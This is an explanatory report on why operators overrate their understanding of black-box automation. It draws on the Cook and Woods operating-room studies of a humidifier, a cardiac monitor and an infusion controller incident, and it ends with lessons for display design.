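# Black-box automation: why operators overrate their understanding of it, and what visual displays change

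## What a black box is and how overrated understanding is measured

People who work with automated devices, from heating controllers to autopilots, often think they understand them better than they do. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have examined this error in cockpits, operating rooms and industrial plants, and more recently in software that learns from data. The error matters most where a person has to take over from the machine, because operators who don't know about a gap in their knowledge have no reason to fill it.

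### Basic terms

A black box is a device or algorithm whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose internal states and rules they cannot. A home heating controller is an ordinary case: the householder sees the dial and feels the radiators, while the program that decides when to fire the boiler stays out of sight. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give the standard formal description of an automatic machine. It has a set of inputs, a set of outputs, a set of internal states, and two rules:

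next state = λ(current state, input)

output = δ(current state, input)

Both rules depend on the current state, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs has to guess the states and rules, and a wrong guess may fit everything they have seen.

An operator is someone who uses or supervises an automated system and must step in when it fails, such as a driver using cruise control. Operators rely on a mental model, an idea of how a device behaves and why, to predict what it will do and decide how to act. A mental model can be useful even when it is wrong. For example, someone might turn a thermostat to its maximum to warm a room faster, as if it were a tap that lets out more heat the further it is turned. If the boiler can only be on or off, the room warms no faster, but it still gets warm, so the person may never discover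 the mistake.

A mode is a state of a device in which a control or message has a different meaning or effect than it has in other states. Letter keys type capitals when Caps Lock is on, and a person who enters a password without noticing this has made a mode error. Feedback is what a device shows its operator about its state, actions and next steps. The light behind a lift button is feedback that the lift has registered the call.

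Calibration is the match between how well people think they understand something and how well a test shows they do. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, explained it to their volunteers by comparing it to a thermometer. Just as a reading of 32°F on a good thermometer always means the temperature at which water freezes, well-calibrated people who say they are 70% sure are right 70% of the time. Overrated understanding is a form of poor calibration in which people think they understand more than a test shows they do.

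### Where the concern came from

By the early 1980s, computers had taken over much of the routine control of industrial plants and airliners. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that this could enlarge the human operator's problems instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the remaining tasks, along with the duty of taking over when something goes wrong. In her account, operators develop knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked, and someone watching a plant that runs smoothly gets little chance to do either. Automation can also hide a developing fault, since a controller that corrects for a drift keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention,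 may need the greatest investment in training.

A 1985 accident closely fitted her description. A China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989; final version 1990), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used the case to argue that the trouble was missing feedback and that people were wrong to blame automation as such. He compared it with the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod, which involved no automation. The captain was incapacitated and did not answer the first officer's callouts, but he hardly ever answered them anyway, so the first officer did not notice anything wrong. Norman then imagined a captain handing the controls to a human colleague instead of an autopilot.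 As the engine lost power, the colleague would probably mention that he was having to correct more and more, whereas an autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them.

Norman's own evidence complicates the remedy, because showing an operator a fact is evidently not enough to get it noticed. Autopilots of this kind turn the control wheel, so the information was already in the cockpit. Norman took part in an informal simulator rerun of another incident, in which an autopilot had masked a fuel leak. The second officer overlooked the turned wheel even though he had read the accident report.

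In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) examine how well operators judge their own understanding of their machines, which neither Bainbridge nor Norman measured. They call this knowledge calibration and draw on studies of pilots and physicians. They suggest several reasons why people might not notice gaps in their own understanding. Operators can get by on a few well-practised methods and so never use the parts of the system they misunderstand. Situations that would expose a misunderstanding are rare, and many computerised devices give too little feedback for anyone to work out the relationships inside them. Devices that look simple make the problem worse because users have no hint that their understanding is incomplete.

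### Errors that look similar

People overrate their understanding of a machine when they think they know more about how it works than they do. This is different from trusting the machine too much, which is a mistake about how well it performs. A lift passenger may trust the lift completely while admitting to knowing nothing about its brakes, and a householder may distrust a heating controller while being wrongly sure of how it works.

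Failing to watch is a matter of attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. The engineer who designed the plant would presumably do little better. Norman later argued that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete, because supervisors come to expect it to work and grow complacent.

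These errors often occur together. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, reports a study of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues in which 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness of the situation, while 45% reported increased complacency and 21% reported relying on it too much. If such drivers were slow to react to a failure, a researcher could not tell from the delay alone which error had caused it.

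An operator may also not know that a function exists. Hollnagel and Dekker discuss the two fatal accidents of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software forced the aircraft into a nose-dive. Neither pilots nor airlines knew that the software was there. People can't misjudge their understanding of a function they have never heard of, and the remedy is to tell them about it. The distinction between ignorance and overrated understanding is less clear when the question covers the whole aircraft. A pilot who claimed to know the aircraft well would have claimed too much, but only because someone had withheld the fact that the software existed.

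### Three ways to measure it

A prediction test asks people to forecast what a system will do in cases they have not seen. If they also state how sure they are of each forecast, as a percentage, the researcher can subtract one average from the other:

overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct

In an invented example, a householder makes ten predictions about a heating controller, such as whether the boiler will fire at 3 a.m. if the bedroom falls to 14 degrees. The householder's average confidence is 85%, but only six of the ten predictions (60%) are correct, a gap of 25 percentage points. This figure is rough because there are so few predictions. One more correct answer would have reduced the gap to 15 points.

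Lichtenstein and Fischhoff applied this subtraction to 71 volunteers, each of whom answered 200 two-choice general knowledge questions (for instance, whether the spleen filters blood or lymph). The average gap was ten points, and all but five volunteers were overconfident. About half had read three pages of instructions that explained probability and calibration in detail. The extra explanation made no difference, which suggests that unfamiliarity with percentages does not cause the gap.

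A single average can conceal errors that cancel out. The long instructions included two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Paul: correct | Baruch: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 10 | 70% | 80% |
| 75% | 20 | 75% | 65% |
| 90% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 20 | 100% | 80% |

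Both got 72 answers right with an average confidence of 72%, so each has a gap of zero. Yet Baruch was wrong on a fifth of the answers he called certain. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also computed a calibration score that detects this error. They squared the difference between stated confidence and proportion correct at each level of confidence, then averaged the squares over all the answers. Paul scores 0, and Baruch scores 0.018 if each row of the table is taken separately. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff would call a person "pretty well calibrated" only below 0.010.

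Block and Ragan (2020) point out in *Micro-entries* that a person may predict a result correctly without knowing why it will happen, and they suggest collecting free-form explanations along with the confidence ratings. The results of prediction tests also depend on which cases are chosen. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe overconfidence as the usual finding for questions of moderate difficulty, and a researcher who tests only a device's oddest behaviour will tend to find a larger gap between confidence and accuracy than one who tests its daily use.

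Researchers can detect overrated understanding without an answer key by having people rate their understanding of a device, try to explain it, and then rate themselves again. The method comes from Rozenblit and Keil's work on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they can explain how something works until they are asked to. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the original procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave a final rating. A fall in the ratings implies that the first one was too high, but the evidence is indirect.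 Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so some of the fall may be a general loss of confidence that has little to do with the device.

The remaining method compares how well operators think they understand the automation with what they do in a staged failure, usually in a simulator. Woods and colleagues describe how unusual situations revealed gaps in pilots' knowledge that ordinary flights had not. Safety depends on how operators behave during failures, but this behaviour is hard to interpret because an operator who responds badly may have been overloaded or looking elsewhere. Some operators have what Woods and colleagues call inert knowledge, meaning that they can recite the relevant fact afterwards but did not recall it when they needed it.

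Endsley cites her own analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between people's rated and measured situation awareness. Situation awareness is people's grasp of what is going on around them and what will happen next, which is related to understanding a device's rules but not quite the same. A correlation also cannot show how far people's ratings are from their measured awareness. It would be perfect even if every operator overrated their awareness by exactly the same amount.

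Subtracting a test score from a self-rating doesn't measure how much a user overrates their understanding, because a rating has no fixed meaning in terms of correct answers. Suppose a user rates their understanding at 6 on a scale of 1 to 7 and then gets 60% of the predictions right. Treating the rating as six sevenths, or 86%, gives a gap of 26 points, but the user never claimed to be right 86% of the time. One person's 6 may also be another's 4, and the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 6 to 7.

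People also don't always answer the same question when they rate their understanding. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, asked students how well they understood how each of 41 devices works. Students were randomly assigned to see photographs of either the whole devices or their parts. The average rating was 5.37 among those who saw whole devices and 4.22 among those who saw parts. Zemla and Corral attribute the difference to people confusing knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. A researcher can compare such ratings with one another, or check whether people who rate themselves higher also score higher, but can subtract a score from a rating only if both are in the same unit.

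### Two claims to test

One claim that follows from this early work is that hiding a device's mechanism makes people overrate their understanding of it. Studies testing this claim have to measure both what people know and how much they think they know, because an operator who knows little about a machine and is aware of that is not overrating their understanding.

The other claim is that showing the mechanism narrows the gap. It can do so by teaching people more or by making them less sure of themselves, but only the first improves their understanding of the machine. Performance is separate from understanding, since a display that shows which button to press may help an operator who understands nothing. People remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered in 1983 how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear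 that they could take it in without thinking. If they learn little but feel well informed, a clear display could widen the gap.

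## A humidifier and a patient monitor in the operating room

The gas that patients breathe under anaesthesia is dry, so anaesthetists often warm and moisten it on its way to the lungs. In the late 1980s, a microprocessor-controlled humidifier, the Marquest SCT 2000, replaced older models in hospitals where Ohio State University researchers worked. Cook, Potter and colleagues (1991), in *Evaluating the Human Engineering of Microprocessor-Controlled Operating Room Devices*, chose to study it because it ought to have been easy to understand. It was small, had one obvious purpose and worked independently of other equipment. They worked out its hidden rules in the laboratory, then asked five users how they thought it worked.

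The users liked the new humidifier. It took less time to set up than the old one, needed less maintenance and left less water condensing in the tubing.

### How the humidifier works

In the humidifier, gas passes over water on a hot plate and picks up vapour. A heated wire keeps the gas warm in the tube leading to the patient, so that water doesn't condense there. A probe at each end of the tube measures the temperature, and a microprocessor uses the readings to adjust the plate and the wire. This is a closed loop, because the device measures the result of its own heating and corrects any error. The user only has to choose a target temperature, which defaults to 37°C, and the device tries to hold the gas at that temperature where it reaches the patient.

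The front of the device has a three-digit temperature display, an eight-character display for alarm messages and a few buttons. None of these shows that the device has two modes. It starts in warm-up mode, which lasts seven to ten minutes while the water heats, and then changes to normal mode. It goes back to warm-up mode whenever someone adjusts the temperature or humidity setting.

The mode matters because it changes what the alarms mean. In normal mode, the device compares the temperature near the patient with the target and sounds an alarm if the two differ by a fixed amount. That test would be useless during warm-up, when the gas is bound to be too cool, so the device checks instead whether the temperature is moving towards the target fast enough. That makes four alarm conditions, but there are only two messages for them, LO TEMP and HI TEMP. The way to clear the alarm also varies:

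| Message | Mode | Condition near the patient | How the user clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LO TEMP | Warm-up | Temperature rising by less than 0.3° a minute | Press the up and down arrows together |
| LO TEMP | Normal | Temperature 0.2° below target | Raise the target by at least 0.1° |
| HI TEMP | Warm-up | Temperature falling by less than 0.3° a minute | Do nothing; it clears when the condition ends |
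| HI TEMP | Normal | Temperature 0.1° above target | Lower the target by at least 0.1° |

Someone who sees LO TEMP can't tell from the message whether to press the arrows or raise the target. They could work it out from how long the device has been on and when a setting was last changed, but only if they know that the modes exist. Even a user who knows the right reset for normal mode can run into trouble, because raising the target clears the alarm but also sends the device back to warm-up mode, as any change of setting does. If LO TEMP then appears again, it has a different meaning and needs a different reset.

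Other alarms need no reset. If the heater wire comes loose, the message HTR WIRE appears and goes away when someone reconnects the wire. After an alarm that needs a manual reset, the heating elements stay off until the user carries out the procedure, and the device gives no clear sign that they are off.

The humidity control is just as hard to find. To change the setting, the user has to press the SET button and the alarm-mute button at the same time. The combination isn't labeled, and users have little reason to expect the alarm-mute button to affect humidity. The setting runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 6. A user might wrongly take that for 60% humidity, and the device never displays the actual humidity.

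### Why a checklist missed the modes

Cook and colleagues reviewed the humidifier twice. In the first review, they applied the design guidelines of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US standards body, as someone with little training in human factors might. Of the guidelines' roughly 180 criteria, 60 applied to the humidifier, and it met all but eight of those.

Most of the faults were small. The hot-plate warning was in small, uncoloured raised letters on a white case. Displays glowed red during normal operation, although the guidelines reserve red for danger. One indicator light sat below the buttons, where the user's hand covered it. The checklist also revealed part of the humidity problem, since the mute button's label gave only one of its two functions and the humidity scale did not correspond to any real measure. The researchers judged that minor changes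 would have brought the device into line with the guidelines without significantly affecting how people used it.

The checklist did not reveal the two modes or the inconsistent resets. A reviewer with a checklist examines the controls and displays one by one, and an unmarked mode isn't visible on any of them. The guidelines also dealt mainly with hardwired equipment, in which a button or light has a fixed function and the designer's main concerns are size, spacing and labelling. In a microprocessor-based device, the software determines what a button or message means, and the meaning can change while the device is running.

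For the second review, the researchers ran the humidifier in the laboratory. They varied the gas flow, the settings and the starting temperature of the water, disconnected sensors, and recorded each state the device entered and what a user could do in it. They then judged the device by three principles: users should be able to tell what state it is in, see which controls will change that state, and keep a mental model that matches how it works. Through this review, they found the modes, the shared messages and the confusing resets.

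Potter presented the work at the Human Factors Society's 1990 meeting. *“Human Factors” Improve Safety; Anesthesia Applications Sought* (Weltner, 1991), a practising anaesthetist's account of the meeting, repeats the conclusion that following the guidelines would not have prevented the design flaws. One device can't show how often checklists fail, and Cook and colleagues had set out to demonstrate the limits of checklists. But their explanation of the failure could apply to other devices. Someone could add "Does the device show its current mode?" to the checklist, but a reviewer who had never seen the device change mode would not know there was a mode to show.

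### What five users believed

One of the researchers, David Woods, interviewed five physicians: a staff member, a second-year resident and three third-year residents. They had used the humidifier in the operating room for one to two months and had attended the manufacturer's introductory session. Woods asked how they used the device, how it worked, which alarms they had encountered and how they had responded. If they left out a feature that the second review had marked as likely to cause errors, he asked about it. The humidifier was not in the room, so they answered from memory.

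None of the five knew the device had two modes. They knew it regulated itself in some way but could not describe how. Only one knew which of the two probes supplied the temperature on the display, and only one knew the humidity was adjustable, though this person did not report ever adjusting it. Nobody knew the procedures for resetting the device after an alarm, and all five said they switched it off, or off and on again.

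Some of their mistakes came from experience with the old humidifier. One user always wanted a setting of 39°C to allow for heat lost in the tubing. This made sense with the old device, but the new one heats the tube and measures the temperature at the patient's end, so a 39°C setting targets 39°C at the patient. Another mistake came from the device's appearance. One user saw no way to adjust humidity except by changing the water level, which was a reasonable guess because the device has a visible water chamber and no humidity control on its panel.

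The strangest belief was one user's conclusion that the humidifier must be monitoring patients' breathing, perhaps by counting breaths. The user had noticed that the LO TEMP alarm sounded when patients were not breathing. This was a coincidence. At the end of an operation, anaesthetists may let carbon dioxide build up in the patient's body so that the patient starts to breathe unaided. The flow of gas through the humidifier often drops suddenly at this point, which sets off the alarm. The user's mental model would have predicted many of the alarms correctly. It would have failed when the alarm had another cause, such as water that was slow to warm up, but the message was the same in both cases, so the user had no reason to doubt the model.

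Another user dealt with a recurring alarm by raising the target temperature, and said this had "kinda fooled it". Raising the target is the correct way to clear a LO TEMP alarm in normal mode, so if the device was in that mode, the user carried out the official procedure while believing it was a trick. A researcher who only watched would have recorded a correct response and wrongly concluded that the user knew the procedure.

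Cook and colleagues later watched people use the humidifier over an extended period while doing unrelated research in the operating room. The power switch was the only control they ever saw anyone touch, and people used it after every alarm. Restarting the device cleared the alarm, so users had little reason to look for another method. But it also returned the device to warm-up mode and gave no indication of what had gone wrong.

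### Apparent simplicity

Several of the users' remarks suggest they did not notice how little they knew. One called the humidifier "a very simple device to figure out". Another liked it because it had only two or three buttons and few dials or numbers. A user describing a frequent alarm began with "I know exactly what it is", started to explain that the patient had not taken enough breaths, and ended with "I'm not sure exactly why".

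Cook and colleagues attribute this to apparent simplicity: a device looks simple because it has few controls, however many rules govern them. On older equipment, wires or levers connected each control to its effect, so the number of controls was a fair guide to how much there was to learn. A microprocessor removes that connection, so designers can give one button several functions, use one message for several faults and leave the current mode off the display. These choices make the front panel look tidier but the device harder to understand. A panel with more buttons and a light for each mode would look more complicated, but users would at least see that there was something to learn.

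In their later book, Woods and colleagues report that some airline pilots admitted after a staged scenario that they had been unaware of gaps in their knowledge. They add that people who don't realise they misunderstand a device are less likely to report problems with it, so the manufacturer may hear little about a design that confuses most of its users. They say these people may also make it harder for investigators to reconstruct an accident.

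Cooper (2014), an engineer who was then executive vice president of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, wrote in his column *Do You Really Know Your Technology?* that many anaesthesia professionals still expected to understand new equipment unaided, and called this hubris. He objected to letting clinicians decide for themselves whether they know enough to use a device, and wanted hospitals to train them and confirm their competence. Such a check would especially help with overrated understanding, because people who wrongly think they understand a device will not volunteer for training. The column is an experienced observer's opinion and offers no measurements. Cooper also quoted the foundation's 2009 position, in which it conceded that the literature did not describe frequent harm to patients from misunderstood equipment and based its case for compulsory checks on logic.

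### What the interviews can support

The interviews are much better evidence that users lacked knowledge than that they overrated it. Even the evidence that they lacked knowledge comes from five people, four in training. If 40% of all users had known the reset procedures, a random sample of five would have included none of them about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). In the later observations, nobody touched anything but the power switch. Other staff presumably used the humidifier during that period too, which makes it less likely that the five were unusual.

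Woods's follow-up questions focused on features the researchers already considered confusing. This was a sensible way to find out whether the design faults had affected users' mental models, and users did make mistakes where the second review had predicted. But questions about the hardest parts of the device can't show what proportion of it the users understood.

Keeping the humidifier out of the room may have made the users look more ignorant than they were. Many people can type quickly but could not draw the keyboard from memory. Similarly, one of the physicians could not recall which buttons to press but expected to work it out if needed. The physician may well have been right about labelled buttons, but this is less plausible for the modes and the humidity control, because the front panel gave no clue to either.

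The larger gap in the evidence is that nobody asked the physicians to rate their understanding or to say how sure they were of an answer, so there is no measure of confidence to compare with their knowledge. Cook and colleagues quote the remarks about simplicity without saying who made them or how many of the five agreed, so a reader can't check whether the people who called the device simple were the ones who knew least about it. The remarks are also ambiguous. Zemla and Corral found that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Physicians who called the humidifier simple may have meant that it was simple to use, which was true on most days, when they could switch it on, leave it at 37°C and forget about it.

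The study also has no comparison that would isolate the effect of hiding the mechanism. The researchers did not interview anyone about the old humidifier or build a version that displayed its mode. One or two months is a short time to learn a device that needs attention only when an alarm sounds, and a poor introductory session could have left users just as ignorant. Particular mistakes closely match particular hidden features, so the design is a likely cause of what users didn't know. The evidence that it also made them overestimate their knowledge consists of a handful of quotations.

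### A new monitor for heart surgery

Staff could leave the humidifier alone for most of an operation, but they have to consult a patient monitor throughout. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied the arrival of a computerised monitor for heart surgery. They examined how physicians used it during 22 heart and chest operations, most of which involved a heart-lung machine. They used process tracing, which means recording people's actions in sequence to reconstruct how they were thinking. Cook, Woods and two colleagues had already described the monitor's introduction in a paper for NASA's *Fourth Annual Workshop on Space Operations Applications and Research (SOAR '90)* (1991). A physician had begun observing on the first day of use and recorded at least two operations a week for several months.

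The monitor replaced several instruments with one colour screen that had windows and menus. Setting it up took 20 to 60 keypresses through at least seven main menu branches. This had to be done as the patient entered the operating room, when the anaesthetists were already very busy, so technicians did it for them. The system sometimes crashed during an operation, and someone then had to repeat the whole setup.

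The new monitor also made it harder to measure cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps in a minute. Anaesthetists had to open a special window, and the system then automatically removed the graph of the patient's blood pressure. They need both measurements at critical moments in heart surgery. The old equipment had always shown both because they came from separate machines. With the new monitor, anaesthetists had to switch back and forth, and each measurement of cardiac output took considerably longer.

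The screen showed blood pressure as numbers, to three significant digits, but these were averages that lagged 20 to 30 seconds behind the patient's actual pressure. A sudden fall appeared at once in the waveform, the moving trace of the pressure. The anaesthetists relied on the waveform, and all of them opened the large pressure graph and tried to keep it on the screen.

Earl Wiener, a cockpit researcher, had coined the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that saves people work when they have little to do and adds work when they are busiest. A hypothetical monitor might save an anaesthetist ten minutes of record-keeping during the quiet part of an operation but add two minutes of work while the patient is coming off the heart-lung machine. It would reduce the total work but take the anaesthetist's attention away when the patient most needs it. Cook and Woods found that the extra work created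 by the new monitor they studied tended to fall at such times.

### How staff adapted

Cook and Woods divide the staff's adaptations to these problems into system tailoring, in which people change the equipment or its setup, and task tailoring, in which they change how they do their own work.

The most inventive example of system tailoring involved the screen layout. When staff monitored three blood pressures and cardiac output, the large pressure graph covered only the small traces of those four measurements. In some lung operations they monitored only one pressure, so other traces, including the patient's oxygen level, moved up into the empty space and the graph hid them. Staff first tried reordering the traces to keep the others above the graph. They gave up because this separated the blood pressure from the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity, and anaesthetists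 and surgeons were used to seeing the two together. They then discovered that they could plug in pressure modules without connecting them to the patient. The monitor reserved screen space for these sham modules, which kept the real traces visible.

Staff also kept using some of the old instruments alongside the new monitor. They relied on the old electrocardiogram monitor throughout the observations, which gave them a backup in a crash.

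Anaesthetists had to use task tailoring when no arrangement of the equipment would help. At first, they often left the cardiac output window open long after they had finished with it, which hid the pressure graph. Once they understood that the screen could show only one at a time, they learned to switch between them at suitable moments. They became quicker at this but still had to do it in every operation, whereas a good screen layout takes effort only once if the machine can save it. The researchers also saw a risk that anaesthetists would measure cardiac output less often because it had become such a nuisance, but did not report that this had happened.

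### What the monitor adds

The monitor study did not test what staff knew about the device or measure how well they thought they understood it, so it can't show that they overrated their understanding. Some of the evidence suggests that they understood parts of it rather well. For example, they plugged in an unconnected module, which they would not have thought to do unless they had worked out how the monitor allocated space on its screen.

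The two devices also differed in what users could see. Users of the monitor saw the pressure graph disappear when the cardiac output window opened, and they learned the connection. The humidifier changed mode with no visible sign, and after a month or two none of the five physicians knew that it had modes. This fits the idea that people correct their mental models when they can see the consequences of a device's rules. The evidence is only suggestive, because anaesthetists also looked at the monitor far more often and had much stronger reasons to learn how it worked.

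Operators can therefore have difficulty with a device without overrating their understanding of it. An anaesthetist who knew every rule in the monitor's software would still have had to choose between seeing the pressure graph and measuring cardiac output. Only a screen with room for both would have removed that choice, not better training or a display explaining why the graph had disappeared.

Neither hospital study measured anyone's confidence or compared a device that gave good feedback with one that gave poor feedback, so neither can support a relationship between poor feedback and poor calibration. Woods and colleagues nevertheless cite both studies as having found one.

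In the monitor study, physicians did get by on a few familiar methods, which can keep gaps in knowledge hidden. Woods and colleagues charted the menu options that physicians used during the first three months and concluded that they had given up many of the monitor's functions to keep it manageable. Successful tailoring also hides the trouble from designers, who see staff working smoothly and may conclude that the equipment suits them.

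People can also lose track of why a workaround exists. In the NASA paper, Cook and his co-authors describe how tailoring becomes standard procedure, which people then follow without knowing its original purpose. A technician who joined the hospital a year later might learn to plug in an extra pressure module before certain operations because everyone did. The routine would work, and the technician could reasonably feel competent, until a software update or an unusual operation changed the screen layout and someone had to know what the module was for.

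## Infusion pumps: an incident in heart surgery and the displays redrawn since

Users of the operating-room humidifier could switch it off after every alarm with little apparent harm to the patient. The same habit is more dangerous with an infusion device, which controls how fast a drug flows into a vein. On some of these devices, the "off" button cuts the power without closing the tube. Woods and colleagues describe a heart operation in which experienced users switched off such a device, assumed that the drug had stopped, and looked elsewhere for the cause of the patient's falling blood pressure.

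### How the controller measured flow

The device was a drip controller, newly introduced to give drugs for blood pressure and heart rate during heart surgery. Fluid from a hanging bag fell in drops through a small chamber in the tubing. The user entered a target in drops per minute. A sensor on the chamber counted the drops, and the controller compared the count with the target and adjusted the flow. If it could not regulate the flow, it stopped, sounded an alarm and displayed a message. It had three buttons, each with several functions, and a small screen for the target rate and the messages.

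Counting drops measures flow indirectly and works only when the fluid falls in separate drops. A blocked tube produces no drops, but neither does a wide-open one, because the fluid runs through the chamber in a continuous stream, a condition called free flow. The controller therefore registered zero drops both when the patient was getting no drug and when the patient was getting far too much.

### The nitroprusside incident

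The patient was having a coronary artery bypass, in which surgeons route blood around narrowed arteries of the heart. Staff had set up five controllers at the start of the day. One held a full bag of sodium nitroprusside (50 mg in 250 ml), a potent drug that lowers blood pressure. Someone had assembled this controller incorrectly, leaving an open path for the fluid, but a stopcock (a small valve) further down the tubing happened to be closed, so nothing flowed yet.

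When the surgeons opened the breastbone, the patient's systolic pressure, the peak pressure of each heartbeat, was above 160 millimetres of mercury. One of the physicians started the nitroprusside at 10 drops a minute.

| Event | Actual flow of the drug | What the controller registered | What the physicians did or believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller starts with the stopcock closed | None | No drops, so it sounded an alarm | Checked the tubing and found the closed stopcock |
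| Physician opens the stopcock and restarts the controller | Continuous stream | No drops, so it sounded the same alarm | Believed that no drug was flowing |
| Blood pressure falls and the physician presses "off" | Continuous stream | Nothing, because it had no power | Believed that the drug was off |
| Physicians search for the cause of the low pressure | Continuous stream until the bag was nearly empty | Nothing | Saw that the controller was off and ruled it out |

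The first alarm was accurate, and the physicians responded to it correctly. That made the second alarm harder to interpret, because it showed the same message under the opposite condition. By then, enough drug had entered the patient to lower the blood pressure substantially. The physician saw the pressure falling, concluded that the patient no longer needed nitroprusside, and switched off the controller. This would have been a sensible decision if switching off the controller had stopped the drug, but it did not.

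Staff later found the bag empty. At 10 drops a minute, it should have lasted more than eight hours, assuming 20 drops to the millilitre, a common drop size, though tubing sets differ.

Several cues that could have revealed the free flow were out of sight. The sensor covered the drip chamber, where a stream would have been visible. An aluminium shield around the bag hid the falling level of fluid. Having several controllers on the stand also made it hard to follow any one tube from its bag to the patient.

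The systolic pressure fell below 60. The physicians gave extra fluid, which did not help, and then repeatedly injected neosynephrine and epinephrine, which raised it. They also quickly put the patient on the heart-lung machine. Woods and colleagues call the choice of drugs ideal for counteracting a large dose of nitroprusside, although the physicians did not know the patient was receiving one. Low blood pressure has many possible causes in heart surgery, and treating it was more urgent than finding the cause. The physicians noticed the nitroprusside bag only when they decided to infuse a counteracting drug and were hanging its bag on the same stand. The patient suffered no lasting harm.

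The physicians were wrong about the controller and trusted their belief enough to rule it out as a cause, but whether they overrated their understanding of how it worked is less clear. Woods and colleagues think the physicians might have reconsidered what "off" meant if the situation had been less demanding. The physicians may have known that a controller without power could leave the tube open but failed to think of it while the patient was in danger. A clear view of the drip chamber might have helped them even if better general knowledge of the device did not.

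### What physicians understood about the controller

This was one of a series of incidents in which controllers of this type delivered a drug when they were supposed to be off or halted. In each case physicians treated the patient successfully without realising that the controller had caused the problem. Moll van Charante, Cook, Woods and colleagues investigated by questioning in detail the people involved and watching physicians use the controller during heart surgery. Woods and colleagues summarise the results in their book.

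The physicians did not know several things about how the controller behaved. For example, it overshot slow target rates, and its control became erratic when staff moved the patient. These problems matter with drugs this potent, but they were not apparent from the small screen.

The alarms gave physicians little chance to learn more. They were remarkably common, and the same problem could produce different messages depending on the controller's mode, which it did not display. When one alarm followed another, physicians had difficulty telling whether any drug had reached the patient in between, which they needed to know to interpret the patient's blood pressure and decide what to do next. The largest number of alarms came when the patient was coming off the heart-lung machine, the busy period when the controller was supposed to save physicians work.

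Setting up the controller took eleven steps. Most were obvious from the parts, since a bag needs tubing and a sensor needs something to attach to. The ninth step was to close a wheel on a clip that pinched the tubing. Nothing visible on the controller showed that this was necessary, and the instruction was on one page of a 40-page manual. Physicians often left it out. Some did not know about it, and those who did had to remember it while preparing dozens of other devices under time pressure. Once assembled, the controller gave no sign that anything was wrong, and checking meant disconnecting the whole assembly. The researchers saw that the step was still easy to forget even after its omission had contributed to an incident.

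Yet the physicians were not generally overconfident about the controller. They seemed well aware that they could set it up wrongly and that it might then fail when they needed it, and they took precautions, though these were largely ineffective. Some of the humidifier's users, by contrast, thought their device was simple. A person can be realistic about one aspect of a machine, such as how easy it is to assemble wrongly, but ignorant of another, such as how it behaves at slow rates.

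Woods and colleagues include poor calibration in a general list of the effects of badly designed computerised devices. The findings about this controller support other effects on the list much better, especially users' trouble detecting their own mistakes. The findings show what physicians did not know and what they worried about, but include no rating of how well the physicians thought they understood the controller.

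### Displays of the patient and displays of the machine

In anaesthesia, some displays show the patient's condition, such as blood pressure and oxygen level, while others show the state of a machine, such as a pump's mode or the amount of drug it has delivered.

Much of the research on anaesthesia displays concerns the patient. *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers* (2006), a review of this work, recommends graphics that combine several measurements into one shape. The shape is symmetrical when the patient's condition is normal and becomes distorted when a measurement is abnormal. The pattern of distortion helps the anaesthetist diagnose the problem, and the shape returns to normal when treatment works. The review reports growing evidence that such graphics could improve performance, but says the lack of conclusive clinical evidence had delayed their use.

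A graphic of this kind might have helped in the nitroprusside incident by suggesting that the patient's blood vessels had widened, which would have indicated a drug rather than blood loss as the cause. It would not have shown that a controller with no power was still letting fluid through. The physicians already knew that the blood pressure was low and treated it well, but they lacked information about the machine. Evidence that patient displays improve anaesthetists' decisions therefore can't show that people understand their equipment better when its workings are visible.

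A display can also contain the necessary information and still fail. Woods and colleagues use the explosion of an oxygen tank on Apollo 13 in 1970 as an example. The pressure in the tank rose to 1,008 pounds per square inch, and three seconds later it was 19. Both values appeared on a flight controller's screen in Houston, but they were among 54 changing numbers, and nobody noticed the fall as it happened. The team took 54 minutes to realise that an explosion in the oxygen system had caused the many faults.

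Woods and colleagues conclude that a display should put each value next to related ones, highlight changes, and show how far the situation has departed from what was expected. A drip controller could, for example, show the volume delivered over the past five minutes beside the volume expected at the target rate. At 10 drops a minute and 20 drops to the millilitre, the expected volume would be 2.5 ml. A physician who saw 100 ml beside that figure would realise that something was badly wrong, even without knowing how the drop sensor worked.

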